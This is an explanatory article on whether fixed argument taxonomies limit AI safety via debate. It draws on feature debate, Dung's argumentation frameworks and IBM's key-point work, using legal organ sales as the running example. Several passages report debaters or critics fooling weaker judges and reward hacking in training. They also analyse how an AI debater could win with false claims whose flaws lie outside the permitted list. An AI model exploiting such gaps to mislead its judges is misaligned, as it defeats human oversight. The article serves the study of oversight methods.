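# Can a fixed taxonomy of arguments cover everything relevant in a language-model debate?

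## What does it mean to debate from a fixed list of arguments?

An argument taxonomy is a list of argument categories that the designers of an automated debate system fix before a debate starts. The system uses the list to produce arguments, to steer what a debater may say, or to label what the debaters have said. Systems with different aims use such lists, including IBM's Project Debater, which argued against people, and language-model debates that help people check the work of other AI systems. A list saves effort and makes debates easier to compare, but it also raises the question of how the system handles a good argument that its designers didn't think to include.

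### Debate as a method of oversight

In AI safety, debate is a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won. The game is zero-sum. The verdict can be used to train the agents to give answers that survive criticism, or to settle the question.

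The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists every relevant consideration, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers, because each raises only the point that matters most.

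This only works if the debaters can reach that point. In the formal description, statements come from a set *S*, which for an ordinary question could contain any sentence of moderate length. Limiting the debaters to a taxonomy makes *S* smaller. If the list covered only climate, price and scenery, Alice could not mention the passport.

As of late 2026, the evidence for debate is encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), model judges improved in three of five pairings. In those three, the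 critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, in training on mathematics problems, adding a critic made it harder for a model to learn to fool its weaker judge. However, they had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer to stop the critic from fooling the judge instead.

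### Motions, arguments and categories

A debate is about a motion, which is a proposal or question. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues at IBM Research, 2019) treats a motion as an action paired with a topic. The action comes from a closed list (ban, legalize, subsidize and so on) and the topic must have a Wikipedia title, so "we should ban smoking" becomes (ban, smoking). From here on, the example is the motion to legalize the sale of human organs.

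An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they support, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines it. For example, "payment would bring in more kidneys" and "more kidneys would save lives" are premises for the conclusion "the state should legalise organ sales". The argument space of a motion is the set of all arguments that anyone could make for or against it. It is bigger than the record of past debates because, as *The Concept of an Argument* points out, one can consider an argument for a policy even if nobody has ever used it. A taxonomy divides all or part of this space into few enough categories to write down.

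One way to group arguments is by theme, meaning what they are about. The IBM team's list has 37 themes, and their usual example is the black market, where the argument is that banning a product may create an illegal trade that is less safe, exploits people and attracts criminals. The same argument works with small changes in debates on organ sales or banning pornography, though Bilu and colleagues think it suits a debate on legalising polygamy less well. Human debaters keep such stock arguments for when they have a few minutes to prepare and know little about the topic.

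An argument scheme is a different kind of category, defined by how an argument gets from its premises to its conclusion. Walton, Reed and Macagno collect 65 schemes in their book *Argumentation Schemes*. The first they explain is argument from sign. In their example, Bob is hiking when he sees tracks that look like a bear's and concludes that a bear has passed. The general form is: A is true in this situation; B is generally true when its sign, A, is true; therefore B is true in this situation. Arguments of this form are defeasible, so it can be reasonable to accept the conclusion now but necessary to withdraw it later, for example if Bob learns that tricksters planted the tracks.

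For that reason, each scheme has a set of critical questions about the standard ways an argument of that form can fail. Helen might ask whether anything other than a bear could explain the tracks. If Bob has no adequate answer, his argument carries no weight until he finds one. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in a later article also called *Argumentation Schemes*, recommend the questions to critics who have no counterargument ready and need a clue about where to attack.

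Finally, attack types classify a challenge by the part of the opponent's argument it targets. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, uses the distinction in formal argumentation theory between attacks on a premise, on the inference rule and on the conclusion. Helen could attack Bob's premise by saying that the tracks are really a large dog's. She could attack the inference from tracks to bear, without disputing the premise, by saying that pranksters often fake bear tracks on this trail. Or she could attack the conclusion directly by producing a ranger who watched the trail all night and saw no bear.

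These divisions group arguments differently. Two arguments about black markets may follow different schemes, and two arguments from sign may be about unrelated subjects.

### Five themes and an argument that fits none of them

Suppose that a debate system has the following five themes for the organ motion, with a claim for each side.

| Theme | For legalising sales | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Individual freedom | Competent adults may do as they please with their own bodies | Society has to protect people from their own bad choices |
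| Saving lives | Payment would ease the shortage of organs for transplant | Other reforms, such as presumed consent, might work better |
| Black market | A ban drives the trade underground, where conditions are worse | A ban makes the trade less visible and less available |
| Medical risk | Payment adds no danger to an operation that unpaid donors already undergo | Removing a kidney kills about one donor in 3,000 |
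| Altruism | People who want to give for free still can | Payment crowds out free donation |

Most of these claims appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs*, and a few follow the wording of the IBM themes. A debate that stayed within this list would sound well informed.

The list leaves out what can be called the pressure argument, which the philosopher Rippon (2014) makes in *Imposing options on people in poverty*. Poor people are often in debt or short of cash for their families' basic needs. If the law let them sell a kidney, they would predictably come under social or legal pressure to sell one to pay their bills, so opening the market would harm them. A common defence of organ markets is that poor people would choose to sell if they could, so a ban must leave them worse off. Rippon replies that this doesn't follow, because selling may be someone's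 best choice once the option exists even if they would have been better off without the option.

Not everybody accepts this reasoning. Radcliffe Richards, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes on coercion by poverty, compares a ban to police who stop a parent from paying a kidnapper's ransom, which removes one of the parent's few options. Her comparison works only if losing an option makes a badly placed person worse off, and defenders of the pressure argument dispute that. Defenders of sales also propose regulation, such as a generous minimum price. Rippon answers that a high price would compensate sellers substantially but would do nothing for those who sell out of desperation. Whoever is right, a judge would want to hear this exchange before deciding the motion, and the five themes give nobody a reason to start it.

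Two of the themes come close to covering the pressure argument. Medical risk is also about harm to sellers, but the pressure would remain even if the operation were perfectly safe. Individual freedom is also about choice, but both of its claims concern whether to respect the choices people make, not which choices they should have to face. The full IBM list does not obviously cover the argument any better. The two claims under its Coercion theme are about whether enforcing a policy works better than persuading people.

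A system that had to label the pressure argument might well still choose Coercion. That would be a forced fit, which means assigning an argument to the nearest category even though it doesn't belong there. Many taxonomies include a residual category, such as "other" or "none", to avoid this. A residual label shows that an argument did not fit but not what the argument was, so a debater cannot use the label to construct an argument.

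Lists of schemes and attack types cover this case much more easily. The pressure argument fits a standard scheme, the argument from negative consequences. As an attack, it grants the premise that poor people would choose to sell but disputes the inference from that premise to the conclusion that a ban is harmful. So an argument can be missing from a list of themes and still fit the other kinds of list. But those lists are less detailed. The claim that payment crowds out free donation is also an argument from negative consequences, so a debater given only that label would have no particular reason to think of debt.

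### What a system does with its list

How much a gap in the list matters depends on how the system uses it. In the simplest arrangement, the list supplies ready-made text. For example, each IBM theme has two opposing claims that people wrote in advance, and software matches a new motion to the relevant themes, which makes their claims available. This method cannot produce an argument that nobody wrote in advance.

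In other systems a language model writes the text and the list restricts what it may write. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes an entry to a competition in generating critical questions. The prompt gives the model the schemes present in a passage, with a definition and a question template for each, and instructs it to use them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) similarly tests the moral reasoning of language models by identifying the scheme behind a model's argument, posing the critical questions for that scheme and scoring the response. The wording of a challenge can vary in such systems, but the kind of challenge must come from the list. This is probably less restrictive than ready-made text, since a language model can depart from its template, but a designer can hardly rely on that to supply what the list lacks.

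The third use is labelling. *R-Debater*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), is a system that reuses material from past debates. A language model tags each stored utterance with one or more of seven schemes, including expert opinion, analogy and negative consequence, and rates how well the speaker used each. If a speaker used a scheme outside the seven, the tags would not record that, but the database would still contain the utterance word for word.

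Only the first two uses can keep an argument out of a debate. Labelling happens after the debaters have spoken, but it can hide an argument from anyone who studies the debate through the labels. People need labels because debates get large. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which a round with *N* agents and up to *S* exchanges per ordered pair yields up to *S* · *N* · (*N* − 1) challenges with their rebuttals, or 40 for five agents and two exchanges per pair. An analyst who sorts these by category and counts them will see only what the categories pick out. Scores can miss arguments in the same way. One component of the score in *TRACE* is the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply, so an excellent objection that is not among the scheme's questions does not affect that component.

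Labelling arguments can also easily lead to restricting them by accident. If developers later select stored arguments by their tags, or reward a model for producing arguments with certain tags, arguments that fit no label will be missing from the debate.

### Which arguments are relevant?

It is reasonable to demand that a taxonomy cover the relevant arguments, but it need not cover the whole argument space, most of which is worthless. People who make this demand may mean different things by it.

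In the loosest sense, an argument is relevant if someone could plausibly make it in a debate on the motion. Bilu and colleagues use this standard in their definition of a theme, which requires that each of its arguments "can plausibly be made" for every motion under it. Human annotators then decide what is plausible. The pressure argument easily meets this standard, and so would many others.

A stricter reading includes only arguments that people actually make. The IBM team also checked this, by asking annotators whether speakers in recorded debates had used the claims on the list. Use is easier to count than plausibility, but the result depends on whose speeches are sampled. For example, the pressure argument appeared in a medical ethics journal, but a dozen student debates on organ sales might not include it. This reading also leaves out arguments that nobody has thought of yet, which is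 a problem if the debaters are supposed to be more capable than their judges.

An argument is decisive if adding it to the debate would change the verdict, and this is the property that matters most for oversight. Whether an argument is decisive depends on the judge and on what the debaters have already said. The pressure argument might change the mind of a judge who favours legal sales because poor people would choose to sell, but it would not change the verdict of a judge who already opposes sales for the sake of altruism. A bad argument can also be decisive. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used devices such as jargon, padding or fallacies. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the devices, even though the underlying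 evidence stayed the same, and this happened whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. For judges like these, a complete list of decisive arguments would probably have to include some bad ones.

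## What does a missing argument do to the verdict?

An argument missing from the taxonomy can change the verdict or have no effect on it. The effect depends on what the missing argument would have answered, what else the debaters could say, and how close the judge was to changing sides. Several mathematical models of debate make this precise.

### One path through the tree

All the possible debates on a question form a tree. The question is the root, each branch is a statement a debater could make next, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete debate. Even for a simple question, the tree is far too big for a person to read. Irving and colleagues argue that the judge doesn't need to read it, because a single path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong. They compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation.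 A beginner can't search them all, but can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. The score is evidence about the opening move because the loser would have played a better reply if there had been one.

This reasoning fails if the loser was not allowed to play the better reply. The problem shows up in the formula that Irving and colleagues use for a debate of two statements. Alice speaks first, and she should win if

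∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge *H* still sides with her on question *q*. If both debaters must choose from a list *T*, the debate tests something else:

∃*x* ∈ *T* ∀*y* ∈ *T* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The two formulas can give different verdicts. Alice may lose a debate she should win because her winning statement isn't in *T*. She may also win a debate she should lose because the only reply that beats her isn't in *T*.

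Suppose Alice gives the common defence of organ markets, that a ban harms poor people who would choose to sell. Bob can reply with medical risk or altruism, and Alice has a good answer to both. The pressure argument would beat her in front of this judge, but it isn't on the list, so Bob can't use it. He argues medical risk instead and loses. The judge reads the same transcript as if no good reply existed.

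Irving and colleagues' own experiment restricted, on a small scale, the evidence debaters could present. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and made it the judge. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, committed to one true and one false digit, and took turns revealing three pixels each. They could reveal only nonzero pixels, which belong to the pen stroke, and never the black background. Debate still helped a great deal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think the restriction probably caused this, since an honest debater could otherwise have refuted an 8 by showing black where the 8 would be white. They report no version of the game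 with background pixels, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the restriction explains.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe debate as a game in which the world, the true answer and the tests a judge can run are outside the designer's control. The designer chooses the legal answers, the order of play, the stopping rule, the payoffs and the communication language, which is the set of things debaters can say. In their extreme example, the designer makes it physically impossible for debaters to communicate in anything but binary code. Adopting an argument taxonomy also restricts the communication language, but less severely.

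They then study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of those features. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Both debaters know every feature's value. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature's value at a time. They never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

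After each side has had *N* turns, the judge calculates the posterior mean of *f*. This is the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how probable the judge thought each world was at the start:

*f̂* = E[*f* | revealed features].

A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and *f̂*, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and *f̂*. Debaters therefore do better when their answers are close to what the judge will finally believe.

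Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins if *f* depends on no more than *N* features (Proposition 9). Either debater alone has enough turns to reveal every feature that matters, and *f̂* then equals *f* whatever the opponent reveals. The guarantee disappears if *f* depends on even one more feature (Proposition 10), though longer debates restore it. Without the guarantee, the error can be 1, the worst possible, in an unlucky world, and for some questions it averages ½.

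They don't solve the problem of a restricted language. Suppose the debaters may name only the features in a set *L*. At most, a debate can reveal all of *L*, which brings the judge to

*f̂*_L = E[*f* | every feature in *L*].

After that the debaters have nothing left to say, so more rounds don't change the remaining error, |*f̂*_L − *f*|. Proposition 9 still holds for the restricted debate, but only when *L* contains every feature that matters to the question.

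### A false claim that wins

In a small example, three features can each be 0 or 1, and a claim is true only if *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₃ = 0. The claim might be that legal organ sales would leave poor people better off. Then *w*₁ = 1 could mean that poor people would choose to sell, and *w*₃ = 1 that a legal market would put them under harmful pressure. Feature 2 could be whether payment crowds out free donation, which has no bearing on this claim. All three features are 1, so the claim is false, but the debaters can name only features 1 and 2 from their list.

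The table gives the judge's probability that the claim is true. In the first row, the judge treats all three features as independent coin tosses. In the second, the judge starts out 90% sure that *w*₃ = 0.

| Judge's starting view | Before the debate | After features 1 and 2 | If someone could name feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% sure that *w*₃ = 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |

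In both rows the debate moves the judge away from the truth. Everything the debaters revealed was accurate, but the list allowed the evidence for the claim and not the evidence against it. In the second row, a debater who answers 1 beats an honest opponent who answers 0 by a payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the debaters could name feature 3, the one who answers 1 would instead lose by 1. AI agents that learned from these payoffs would learn to answer 0.9 for a false claim.

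The judge's 0.9 is the best available estimate if its starting view is accurate, because the claim is then true in 90% of the worlds where *w*₁ = 1. But people want debates to catch the other 10%. The 90% figure also holds only if the world was drawn at random. An AI system that chooses which claims to make could pick ones whose flaws are not on the list, and then far more than 10% of them might be false. Kovařík and Carey's judge would not correct for this, because it updates as if nobody had selected the evidence strategically.

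A more suspicious judge might do even worse, by reasoning that the opponent would have mentioned any problem with feature 3. That inference is sensible in an unrestricted debate, and it is why one path can be evidence for a whole tree. But with the restricted list, it takes the judge from 0.5 to 1, complete confidence in a false claim. A judge who knows that the debaters can't name feature 3 would learn nothing from their silence and stay at 0.5. So judges should at least know what the debaters are not allowed to say.

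Economists have studied whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition at all. For one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, although it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Lipman and Seppi (1995) are more optimistic. Their *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* shows that a decision-maker who knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict can reach the right conclusion even if the speakers can prove surprisingly little. This looks promising for debate, where the debaters' interests conflict by design. However, a debater who can't raise a claim at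 all is more limited than one who can raise it but can't prove it.

A single gap can also make the rest of the list useless. Kovařík and Carey consider a question where *f* is 1 if an odd number of the first *K* features are 1. A judge who starts out thinking each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 stays at 0.5 until the last of the *K* is revealed, since that feature could make the count odd or even. If the list omits that feature, the debaters can reveal all the others and the judge will still have learned nothing about the answer. Few motions depend this heavily on every feature, so the example is best treated as a worst case.

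Other theoretical results about debate also depend on what the debaters can express. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that a fixed number of human judgements can be enough to check a long computation. A key requirement stated in the paper is that the debaters can write out their reasoning in natural language, in a form that careful people could have checked. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol with a finite set of strategies for each debater, so its guarantees also apply only to what the debaters can say using those strategies.

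### Arguments that defeat other arguments

In feature debate, nothing a debater says can cancel a feature that has already been revealed, but many real arguments work by defeating other arguments. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) introduced the standard model of how they do this. He wanted to capture the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". His argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, and it leaves out their content.

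Of the several rules for deciding which arguments to accept, the most cautious gives what Dung calls the grounded extension. The judge first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then every argument whose attackers are each attacked by an already accepted argument. The judge repeats the second step until it adds nothing new.

Take four arguments about organ sales:

- A: A ban leaves poor people worse off, because they would choose to sell.
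- B: Legal sales would put poor people under pressure to sell, which would harm them.
- C: A generous minimum price would make up for that harm.
- D: A high price does nothing for people who sell out of desperation.

B attacks A, C attacks B and D attacks C. Suppose for simplicity that each attack succeeds unless something defeats the attacker.

| Arguments in the debate | The judge accepts | Verdict on A |
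|---|---|---|
| A | A | Accept |
| A, B | B | Reject |
| A, B, C | A, C | Accept |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | Reject |

With each addition the verdict on A flips. C never mentions A, but it rescues A by defeating B.

A list can cover more of the arguments on a motion and still lead to worse decisions. If all four arguments are relevant, the right verdict is to reject A. A list with only A and B produces that verdict, but adding C makes the verdict wrong. Only three of the eight possible lists that contain A produce the right verdict: A and B; A, B and D; and all four.

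A missing argument can also leave a dispute unsettled. In Dung's example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These arguments attack each other, so the cautious judge accepts neither. The first speaker then says that her government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it, and he wins if the exchange stops there. If a list didn't allow that statement, the judge couldn't give a verdict.

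*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2014) classifies the effects of adding one argument. A change is conservative if the judge accepts exactly the same arguments as before. Adding C to a debate that already contains A, B and D is conservative because D defeats C. Adding D to a debate with A, B and C is an "altering" change because the judge drops A and C and accepts B and D. The paper calls a change "decisive" only if there was no verdict before, or several rival verdicts, and the change leaves a single one, as the remark about terrorism does. The term "decisive argument" is used more broadly here and also covers D.

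They also distinguish arguments by their distance from the one in question. An argument indirectly attacks another if the chain of attacks from the first to the second has an odd number of steps, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. B and D are one and three steps from A, so they indirectly attack it, while C is two steps away and indirectly defends it. An argument with no chain leading to A can't affect the cautious judge's verdict on A. Chains can branch, so an argument may attack A by one route and defend it by another.

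### When can no further argument change the verdict?

Researchers call a verdict stable if nothing the debaters have left unsaid could change it. Knowing whether a verdict is stable would be useful before closing a debate. Testerink, Odekerken and Bex introduced the idea in 2019 for arguments built from a fixed set of rules, and Mailly and Rossit adapted it to Dung's frameworks in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020).

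In an incomplete argumentation framework, some arguments are certainly present and others may or may not be present. A completion is one way of settling every uncertainty. If the attacks between arguments are known, *n* uncertain arguments give 2ⁿ completions. The verdict on an argument is stable if it is the same in every completion.

If A is certain and B, C and D are uncertain, there are eight completions, the eight lists counted above. The judge accepts A in five and rejects it in three, so the verdict is not stable. Once the debaters produce both B and D, the verdict becomes stable, because the judge will reject A whether or not anyone mentions C.

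If a verdict is not yet stable, the next step is to find out which uncertain arguments could affect it. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (2024) formally defines when uncertain arguments and attacks are relevant. In effect, adding an argument is relevant if its presence would change the verdict under some way of settling the other uncertainties. C is relevant while D is still uncertain, because C would rescue A if D never came up. Once D is in the debate, C is no longer relevant. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) studied relevance to whether a given set of arguments is acceptable under a chosen rule. They proved that the answer is stable exactly when none of the uncertain elements is relevant. They also define an uncertainty as strongly relevant if no stable answer can be reached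 without resolving it.

A system for taking reports of online trade fraud, which hundreds of people have used every day since September 2019, checks whether a verdict is stable so that it can avoid asking unnecessary questions. Its method is based on a fast algorithm by Testerink and colleagues. According to Mailly and Rossit, the algorithm is always right when it labels a verdict stable, but it misses some stable verdicts.

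An exact check is harder. *Justification, stability and relevance* shows that, for the cautious rule, deciding stability is coNP-complete and deciding relevance is NP-complete. One completion with a different verdict proves that a verdict is unstable, but no known method can confirm stability quickly in every case. Just 30 uncertain arguments allow more than a billion completions. Some of Dung's other rules make the problem even harder. Xiong and Zhang's version of the problem is easier, and they found fast methods for three of the five rules they studied. Mailly and Rossit add that existing software often works well in practice.

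For debates with a taxonomy, the definition of stability is a bigger problem than the computing time. Mailly and Rossit define stability relative to a finite "argumentation universe", which contains every argument that could come up. This may be realistic for fraud reports, where a fixed set of rules determines what counts as fraud and the system knows which facts it can ask about. For organ sales, the obvious candidate for the universe is the taxonomy itself. If the taxonomy contains A, B and C but not D, the debate is stable as soon as the debaters have used all three. The judge accepts A, and a stability check finds that nothing can change this, because D isn't in the universe. The check can find arguments the debaters haven't used only if the designers listed them.

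Adding a placeholder for unknown arguments doesn't help either. If the universe includes a possible unknown attack on A, and nothing is certain to defeat it, then accepting A can never be stable. The same is true of most other conclusions, since someone might have an unforeseen objection to them. A designer has to supply some reason to think an unknown objection is unlikely or weak, because the framework doesn't contain one.

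### Lists that are richer on one side

So far the examples have involved a single missing argument. A list can also have many good arguments on one side and few on the other. Kovařík and Carey provide a way to calculate the effect when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a particular car. They measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. Each argument then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

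log-odds after the debate = starting log-odds + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + ev_n,

where ev is positive for an argument in favour and negative for one against. The arguments fall into two piles, plus a third of irrelevant ones. Each debater plays the strongest argument left in his or her own pile, and turns to the irrelevant ones if it runs out.

Suppose a motion has five arguments on each side, all equally strong. Each argument in favour doubles the odds, and each argument against halves them. A judge who starts at 50% and hears all ten arguments ends at 50%. Now suppose the list includes all five arguments in favour but only two against. If each side has two turns, the judge still ends at 50%, because neither debater has run out of arguments. If each side has five turns, the side against runs out after two, so the odds rise to 2⁵ ÷ 2² = 8 to 1 and the judge ends up 89% sure. The extra rounds here help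 only the side with more listed arguments, whereas longer debates usually help an honest debater.

More generally, if there is time for every argument, the error in the judge's log-odds is the total strength of the missing arguments against the motion minus the total strength of the missing arguments for it. Gaps on the two sides can cancel out, but having the same number of entries on each side doesn't ensure this, because the entries may differ in strength. The five themes on organ sales look balanced in this way, but the pressure argument is missing from the side against. A judge might be 60% in favour of legal sales (odds of 3 to 2) after hearing everything on the list. If the pressure argument would divide those odds by three, hearing it would bring the judge to odds of 1 to 2, or 33% in favour.

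The same model leads to a rule for stopping debates early. If debaters use their strongest arguments first, a debater's later arguments can't be stronger than the one they just played. Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge can therefore stop once the losing side has too few turns left to catch up. A restricted list undermines this rule because the strongest argument a debater has played is only the strongest one on the list, and an unlisted argument could be stronger.

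Independence is a strong assumption. The pressure argument counts against legal sales and also undermines argument A. Simple addition misses the second effect, so the 33% in the example may be too high.

### Harmless and decisive omissions

Omitting an argument is harmless if a listed argument has the same effect. If Bob has another listed reply that beats Alice just as surely, he will use it and still win. In feature debate, the same is true if the missing feature always has the same value as a listed one. If *w*₃ were always equal to *w*₂, a judge who was told feature 2 would also know feature 3, and the false claim in the earlier example would lose. A list therefore often needs only one version of an argument. Omitting an argument is also harmless if an accepted argument would defeat it at once, as D defeats C, or if it is too weak to overturn the judge's current view.

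A missing argument changes the verdict if it bears on the conclusion, nothing on the list can substitute for it, and it is strong enough to make the judge change sides. This is especially likely when it is the only good answer to an argument on the list. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where one debater can reveal an unlikely problem, which reduces the judge's belief in a true claim to 0, and the other can restore that belief by revealing an equally unlikely fix. They use this to show how a dishonest debater can waste an opponent's time. If the list contains the problem but not the fix, the honest debater loses, whereas leaving out both would have done no damage. Designers who add an objection to a list should therefore also add the best replies to it.

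Bad arguments can also decide a debate, so leaving one out can improve the verdict, and a designer might exclude known fallacies for that reason. But an objection that looks like a fallacy to the designer may turn out to be sound, and a fixed list gives the debaters no way to say so.

Testing directly whether an omission was decisive requires knowing the missing argument, so that the old debate can be judged again with it added. Without knowing the argument, one can still work out how strong it would have to be to change the verdict. A judge who is 60% sure will change sides if the argument cuts the odds by a little more than a third, while a judge who is 89% sure will do so only if it cuts them by a factor of more than eight. Close verdicts are therefore most at risk from a gap in the list, although one missing fact can reduce a belief of 90% to zero, as the example with feature 3 shows.

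## How is coverage measured, and how can unlisted arguments be counted?

One can estimate how many arguments a list leaves out without knowing what they are, but the estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

### Hit rate and argument coverage

Take a record of speeches on a motion. Each time a speaker makes an argument, that is one mention, and all the mentions of the same argument make up one distinct argument. The hit rate is the share of speeches, or of motions, for which at least one listed argument applies:

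hit rate = speeches with at least one match ÷ all speeches.

Argument coverage takes in every argument in the record. Suppose there are *n* mentions of *S* distinct arguments, and argument *i* comes up *c*ᵢ times. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if that argument matches an entry in the taxonomy and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage by mention = Σ *c*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ÷ *n*,

coverage by distinct argument = Σ *m*ᵢ ÷ *S*.

In a hypothetical example, researchers record ten speeches against legalising organ sales and find 40 mentions of 22 distinct arguments. Their list contains the five claims against sales from the earlier table of themes. Four come up four times each, the fifth comes up twice, and every speaker uses at least one of the five. Of the 17 unlisted arguments, five come up twice and twelve only once.

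| Measure | Matched | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 10 speeches | 10 speeches | 100% |
| Coverage by mention | 18 mentions | 40 mentions | 45% |
| Coverage by distinct argument | 5 arguments | 22 arguments | 23% |

The hit rate also rises with speech length. If 45% of mentions match and speakers choose their arguments independently, a speech with *k* arguments contains at least one match with probability 1 − 0.55^*k*. With the same list, that probability is 91% for four arguments and more than 99% for ten.

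A designer can use a hit rate to check whether a system will have anything to say. Coverage by mention estimates how much of a typical debate the list can represent. For oversight, coverage by distinct argument probably matters more, because an argument that only one speaker in a hundred thinks of may still be decisive. But none of the three measures accounts for an argument's effect on the verdict.

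Researchers who conduct interviews face a similar choice, and they often continue until new interviews bring few or no new themes, a point they call saturation. According to *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, the goal is usually to collect the most important ideas rather than all of them, and one can judge importance by how often or how early people mention an idea. That makes sense for describing what a group thinks, but in a debate an argument may be rare only because it is hard to think of, not because it is weak.

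### Key points written in advance

IBM's work on key points is a good test of how much a fixed list can cover. A key point is a short, high-level argument that stands for many similar ones. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) sampled 250 arguments on each of 28 controversial topics from a collection written by crowd workers, leaving out arguments of low quality or with an unclear stance. A professional debater who had not seen the arguments then wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic. The debater spent ten minutes per side listing ideas, merged overlapping ones, and kept those that crowd workers seemed most likely to choose. This took two days and produced 378 key points.

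Eight annotators read each argument and marked all the key points it matched, or "none". The argument counted as matched if at least 60% of them agreed on a key point, as unmatched if at least 60% chose "none", and otherwise as ambiguous. Of the 6,568 arguments that remained after quality checks, 72.5% matched a key point, 4.7% matched none and 22.8% were ambiguous.

Coverage by mention was therefore between 72.5% and 95.3%, depending on how many of the ambiguous arguments one counts as covered. One of these was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. The annotators split between two key points, that nobody can regulate homeschools and that parents are not qualified as teachers. Each captures part of the argument, but neither mentions indoctrination. The argument that human cloning would worsen overpopulation was a clearer omission, because it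 matched no key point.

This is an impressive result for two days' work by one person, and it counts against the view that a fixed list must miss most of what people say. However, the arguments were short and came from crowd workers, and the debater was trying to guess what crowd workers would write, so the same list might cover fewer of the arguments that specialists make.

Bar-Haim and colleagues also ranked each side's key points by the number of arguments they matched, and added them one at a time. The sixth and seventh added less coverage than the earlier ones, which they took as a sign that seven were enough. But ranking key points by popularity nearly guarantees that the last ones add least. The levelling off can't show how much coverage would be added by an eighth point that the debater never thought of. The debater also often misjudged which points would be popular, since 135 of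 the 378 key points matched fewer than three arguments.

### How reliable are the matches?

Annotating thousands of arguments by hand is slow, so Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Enhancing Argument Summarization*, proposed an automatic measure. It compares a machine-written summary with a reference list of key points:

coverage = reference key points that the summary matches ÷ all reference key points.

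A small language model, trained on Bar-Haim and colleagues' data, determines what counts as a match. This version gives every key point equal weight, so it is a form of coverage by distinct argument. On compulsory child vaccination, for example, the most popular of nine key points had 50 arguments behind it and the least popular had four, but omitting either lowers a summary's score by one ninth.

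To test the measure, Khosravani and colleagues assembled sets of arguments that covered exactly 100%, 75% and 50% of the key points. The measure gave 83%, 77% and 65%. These scores are in the right order but too close together, so a score of 77% is hard to interpret by itself. ROUGE, a standard measure based on shared words, gave all three sets almost the same score. The new measure was less dependable on summaries written by real systems. It put the coverage of the best one at 36% when the true figure was 60%, and ranked it below the second best.

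When calculating the true figures, they also put all the arguments that matched no key point under one heading, so a summary that included any one of them received credit for the whole group. Counting this residual category as a single argument hides exactly the arguments that a test of coverage should find.

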